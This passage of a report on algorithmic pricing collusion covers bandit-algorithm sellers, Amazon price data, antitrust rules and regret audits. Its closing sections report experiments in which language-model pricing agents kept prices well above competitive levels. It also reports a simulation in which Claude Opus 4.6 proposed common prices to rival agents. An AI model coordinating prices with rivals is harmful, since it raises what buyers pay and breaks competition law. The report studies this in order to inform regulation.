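Light and Wang are also more cautious about the value of information. In their two-seller examples, observing the rival's price can raise or lower a seller's revenue, depending on demand and the rival's behavior. Wu and Zeevi assume that sellers test prices independently, so their sellers cannot profit from correlated tests. If outside forces align the tests, ignoring the rival keeps prices up, and a seller that starts to watch its rival may lower both sellers' prices.

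### Prices on Amazon

There is little field evidence on this mechanism. Hansen and colleagues reanalysed Amazon data from Chen, Mislove and Wilson, who recorded sellers' prices for best-selling products every 25 minutes during two periods in 2014 and 2015. For each of 830 products, they compared the two most prominent sellers that offered Prime shipping.

The distribution of correlations between the two sellers' prices had peaks near 0 and near 1, resembling the simulations of noisy and calm markets. Software that tracks competitors does not seem to explain this pattern, although it could also make prices move together. The median correlation was 0.54 for pairs in which Chen and colleagues had identified neither seller as using such software, 0.22 where they had identified one and 0.14 where they had identified both.

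Hansen and colleagues then looked for an effect of noise. Amazon does not publish sales, so they used the day-to-day variance in the number of new reviews as a stand-in for the variance of demand. In the quarter of products with the least variation, the top two sellers charged more relative to the product's other sellers than they did in the remaining products (p < 0.01 in both statistical tests). The top two sellers' prices were also more closely correlated, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.09 and 0.02).

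Both patterns fit the theory, but Hansen and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism caused them. They could not observe the sellers' algorithms, the demand for each product or the sellers' costs, and the products were not a random sample. A change in wholesale prices, for example, would move two sellers' prices together without any learning. The stand-in for noise is also a problem, because products that sell slowly get few reviews, and small counts vary less than large ones. The quarter of products with the least variation may simply contain the slowest-selling ones. A price that is high relative to other sellers' prices also need not be supracompetitive. Across all 830 products, the top two sellers' median price was $1.04 below the average of the others, and nobody can determine the Nash price without cost data.

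## What antitrust law can do, and what follows for markets of AI agents

Whether high prices break cartel law depends on how firms came to charge them. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal deal. Reaching the same high prices without such contact is called tacit collusion, and Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that it is legal in the US. The two sellers in the 2021 model do even less to coordinate. Each chose a textbook algorithm on its own, gives it only the seller's own prices and profits, and never responds to its rival.

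### Rules that depend on an agreement

The main US government case on pricing software concerns apartment rents. RealPage sells landlords software that recommends rents, and by its own estimate controls at least 80% of the market for such software. In *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the Department of Justice alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage nonpublic data on leases and occupancy, knowing the software would use it to price rivals' apartments. The government treated this as an agreement to share information and align prices. A federal judge approved a settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). According to the Department of Justice, the settlement bars the software from using competitors' nonpublic data when it sets rents, and requires any nonpublic data used to train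 RealPage's models to be at least 12 months old.

The government has since negotiated a similar decree with Willow Bridge, one of the landlords. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) bars Willow Bridge's own pricing software from using outside nonpublic data and from pooling data from buildings with different owners, but allows it to use a building's own data. If Willow Bridge ran a separate copy of UCB for each owner, using only that owner's rents and vacancies, it would comply with these terms and still recreate the conditions of the 2021 model. Another clause prohibits Willow Bridge from agreeing with other landlords, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product. This would cover rivals who adopted UCB by arrangement, but not rivals who each chose it independently.

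California's AB 325 took effect in January 2026 and applies to all industries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025), defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that uses competitor data to influence a price. Two UCB sellers may well share a methodology, since the definition does not require a common vendor, but they do not use competitor data. (A seller's profit depends on its rival's price, but it would be a stretch to call a firm's own sales records competitor data.) Even a common pricing algorithm is illegal under AB 325 only if a firm uses or distributes it as part of a conspiracy or coerces someone into adopting the algorithm's recommendations.

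AB 325 also makes it easier to sue. A complaint under California's antitrust act now only has to allege a plausible conspiracy and doesn't need facts that tend to rule out independent action. A buyer who noticed two UCB sellers' prices moving together might therefore be able to bring a case that avoids early dismissal. To win, the buyer would still have to prove a conspiracy, and the sellers' code and records would show that each seller set its prices from its own data.

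Federal courts don't require proof of a meeting either. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels that used a common pricing platform. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that the hotels gave the platform current nonpublic data, understood that their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. Only the last allegation fits a UCB seller, which always charges the price its algorithm picks.

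Small changes in the facts would change the likely legal answer:

| Situation | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Each seller chooses UCB on its own | Legal under all the rules above |
| The sellers agree to use UCB to keep prices high | Illegal agreement |
| A vendor runs UCB for both and pools their nonpublic data, and both know it | Open to claims like those against RealPage and the hotels |
| A vendor sells both the same program but keeps their data apart | Legal unless there is other evidence of an agreement |

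Legislators could go further and forbid pricing software to use rivals' prices. This might stop algorithms like those of Calvano and colleagues, which would no longer see the price cuts they punish. It would not change the 2021 result, because UCB sellers already ignore rivals' prices. Mallesh Pai made this point in INFORMS's *When AI is Used to Set Prices* (2021), a press release on the paper. A ban could make matters worse by turning informed sellers, who earned only the Nash profit in Wu and Zeevi's simulations, into oblivious ones.

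### Dominance without an agreement

EU law has one rule that does not depend on an agreement, Article 102 of the treaty, which prohibits dominant firms from abusing their position. Several firms can be dominant together, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) confirm that this collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination alone. The guidelines have applied since 10 October 2026, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*. The Commission acknowledges that such enforcement has been rare but says the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

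The Commission names four factors that matter for such a finding. The firms must be able to reach a common understanding of how to coordinate, and to monitor whether the others keep to it. They must also have reason to fear the consequences of deviating, and competitors and customers must be unable to undo the result. The Commission expects algorithms to help mainly with the first two, by making it easier for dissimilar firms to coordinate and for firms to observe their rivals' behavior.

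Two UCB sellers do not fit this test well. They have no common understanding. It is less clear whether they can monitor each other, since managers may be able to look up a rival's price even if their software ignores it. To show deterrence, the Commission does not require proof of a threat or of actual retaliation, and it accepts that the prospect of normal competition can be enough. Undercutting a UCB seller eventually brings its price down, but the consequences have to come soon enough to convince firms not to undercut. In the two-price example, a seller that undercuts after two years of high prices gains for about eight months before the rival's price comes down. The sellers also don't keep prices high out of fear, because they have no sign that undercutting would be profitable.

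A finding of collective dominance would still not be enough, because dominance itself is legal. The guidelines deal with conduct that excludes competitors, whereas high prices tend to attract them. Excessive pricing is a separate kind of abuse, but the same principles for establishing dominance apply. Of these rules, the one against excessive pricing comes closest to covering the 2021 case, because an abuse generally requires no proof of intent. But to use that rule, an authority would need a court to accept that firms can be coordinating even when they are not responding to each other.

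### What the law should cover

One view is that the law should prohibit only agreements and strategies that reward high prices and punish price cuts, which is how Harrington defines collusion. Firms know whether they have made an agreement, and investigators can force a price cut to see whether an algorithm punishes it, as Calvano and colleagues did. Two UCB sellers would not be liable, on the grounds that they have made a mistake that a better-informed competitor could exploit.

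A common argument for leaving tacit collusion alone is weaker for UCB sellers. The argument is that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react, but a UCB seller at the high price already ignores its rival's reactions. It is also passing up profit, and would cut its price if it estimated its demand correctly.

In the two-price example, buyers pay 0.80 instead of 0.40 and buy a third less, whether the sellers conspired or miscalculated. Another view is therefore that harm to buyers should be enough for liability. But a seller would not know how to obey a law based on harm alone. It cannot work out the Nash price without knowing its rival's costs and demand, and whether it reaches that price depends partly on what the rival does. Lawmakers would also have to explain why two sellers may not charge a price that a lawful monopolist may charge.

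Hartline proposes a standard under which a seller should not keep passing up profit it could have earned given what its rivals charged. Each seller can meet this standard on its own.

### How a regret audit works

The measure is swap regret. For each price a seller charged, an auditor takes the periods in which the seller charged it and works out which single price would have earned the most in those periods, with rivals' prices unchanged. The seller's regret is how much more it would have earned at that best price. The auditor adds up the regrets for all the prices charged and divides by the total number of periods. Hartline counts a seller as competitive if this average shrinks towards zero over time.

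Over 2 million periods of the two-price game, two UCB sellers both charged 0.80 about 99.5% of the time. In those periods each earned 0.192 but could have earned 0.24 by undercutting, a regret of 0.048. In the other periods both charged 0.40 and had no regret, because a seller that charged 0.80 instead would have earned nothing. The average regret is 0.995 × 0.048, or just under 0.048 per period. This is about a quarter of each seller's profit, and it does not shrink with time. Two sellers that always charge 0.40 have no regret.

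The auditor doesn't need the source code or evidence of intent. The standard covers both algorithms that learn to punish price cuts and those that make statistical mistakes, and Hartline places the 2021 UCB sellers in the second group. The standard still permits innocent parallel pricing. If two sellers raise prices together because each has seen signs of higher demand, neither has regret as long as it responded well to what it knew.

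But the sellers' records contain almost no evidence of the 0.24, because the sellers test the low price together. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline and colleagues therefore require sellers to keep extra data that can demonstrate low regret. In its original form, the audit works only if the seller's algorithm gives every price some minimum chance of selection. UCB does not choose prices at random, so sellers using it could not pass without changing their software. Hartline and colleagues designed the audit so that sellers can adapt any low-regret algorithm to it while losing only a little profit and time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) relaxes the requirement that every price have a chance of selection.

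Suppose each seller has to charge 0.40 in a randomly chosen 1% of periods. The seller will undercut its rival in nearly all these tests and earn 0.24 on average. How long the auditor has to wait depends on the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, about 23 tests are enough to estimate the average to within half of the 0.048 gap, which takes 24 days at one price every 15 minutes. At a ratio of 1, it takes about 2,300 tests, or six and a half years. The markets where UCB sellers reach the highest prices have little noise, so they are also the quickest to audit. Hartline's general guarantee is more demanding because it has to hold for any algorithm. Under it, halving the minimum chance of selecting each price quadruples the number of periods the auditor needs.

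Costs are a bigger obstacle. The sellers in the example have no costs, but an auditor may not know that, and Hartline's method assumes whatever cost makes the seller's regret smallest. A seller sells 0.24 units at the high price and 0.60 if it undercuts, so a cost per unit reduces its profit more when it undercuts. Once the cost exceeds 0.13, undercutting is less profitable than keeping the high price. An auditor who cannot rule out such a cost would have to clear the sellers, even though they charge twice the Nash price. If sellers could choose any price, the cost would have to be 0.53, or two thirds of the price they charge, for undercutting not to raise profit. An auditor could more easily rule out a cost that high.

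Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in their 2025 simulations: a regulator who knew very little about costs could miss prices above the competitive level. They suggest that a "rule of reason" could help. Under this US approach, courts weigh the circumstances of each case instead of condemning a practice outright.

High regret also does not prove that a price is too high. The sellers who get stuck at 0.30 in Cooper and colleagues' model could each earn 0.121 instead of 0.117 by charging 0.37, so they have some regret even though their customers benefit. Before accusing a seller of harming buyers, an auditor would have to check whether the seller charged too much or too little.

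### Liability and required price tests

Holding a firm liable for a poor statistical model would be a large step. UCB is a standard algorithm with a proven performance guarantee, and a firm can install it without intending harm. The high prices also arise only if the firm's rival runs similar software. But both sellers earn a third more than at the Nash price, so they have little reason to look for the mistake. If firms were liable only for mistakes they knew about, they would be safest not checking. A regulator could avoid this by treating a failed audit as a warning and holding the firm liable if it doesn't then repair its software.

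The random price tests that an auditor needs could also prevent the high prices, since tests of this kind kept Hansen and colleagues' epsilon-greedy sellers close to the Nash price. A seller at the Nash price of 0.40 that tries 0.80 in 1% of periods loses only about 1% of its profit.

Adding random tests to UCB might not be enough, however. After 10,000 periods, the two sellers have charged the low price together about 2,000 times. If everything else stayed the same, 100 random tests that each earned 0.24 would raise the average profit at that price only from 0.144 to 0.149, still far below the 0.192 at the high price. The software would have to compare prices using the random tests alone, or give them much more weight. The sellers' tests must also be independent of each other. If two copies of a program start their random-number generators from the same seed, they will test the same prices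 at the same time.

### Markets of AI agents

A UCB seller performs very well alone but badly next to a copy of itself, because it treats the copy's behavior as noise. Other automated agents could fail in the same way, and testing one agent at a time would not reveal the failure. This risk matters more as firms hand pricing to language models, since many firms may use the same model.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had small language models from four providers set prices in simulated markets with four sellers. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each set to the lowest level of reasoning its provider allows. Lee told each model to maximize its firm's long-run profit but did not tell it how demand works. In every period, each model received all four sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 20 periods, along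 with a short note it had written to itself. The sellers could not communicate. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50.

The Nash price in this market is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.05. The profit scale runs from 0% at the Nash profit to 100% at the joint-monopoly profit.

| Sellers | Average profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
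|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
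| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Profits can be low even when prices are high. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the joint-monopoly price that the sellers lost too many customers to make high profits.

Mixing language models did not reliably protect buyers, whereas mixing bandit algorithms brought prices close to the Nash level. Average profits were 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Compared with what the single-model results would suggest, profits tended to be higher when Gemini was one of two models and lower when Claude was paired with DeepSeek or GPT. None of these differences remained statistically significant in Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence that mixing helps is strongest for markets with one seller using each model, where half the runs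 ended near the Nash profit.

Some of this resembles the 2021 mechanism. Given the same information, all copies of Gemini opened at 3.00 and all copies of Claude at 2.50 in every run, while the opening prices of GPT and DeepSeek copies varied widely. The sellers also passed up large gains. If three sellers charge the joint-monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. In four of the all-Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the Nash profit. The threat of punishment doesn't explain this well, because after period 30 Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

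The differences are at least as important. These sellers could see their rivals' prices, so they were not treating them as noise. They also wrote about their rivals, and about half of the notes by Gemini and Claude contained "cooperate" or "coordinate". Lee warns, however, that such text need not reflect how a model chose its price. UCB sellers go wrong while they keep testing prices in step with each other, whereas Claude and Gemini sellers largely stopped changing prices after the first 30 periods. In that respect they are more like the sellers in Cooper and colleagues' model, whose prices freeze because nobody experiments.

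Lee used one prompt and the cheapest models, and notes that larger models may behave differently. The experiment still shows why developers need to test pricing agents in markets with different mixes of models. Results from single-model markets did not predict those from mixed markets, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling.

The results also make it harder to decide which firm to hold liable. When two models shared a market, Gemini tended to pull prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less. Penalizing the firm whose model led prices up would often punish the firm that gained less from the increase.

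Existing law applies more easily when agents communicate with each other. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the AI testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending-machine business. The model later wrote that its "pricing coordination worked". Such a proposal between human managers would be classic evidence of an agreement, but when AI agents are involved, a court would first have to decide whether a firm can make an agreement through software that nobody told to seek one.
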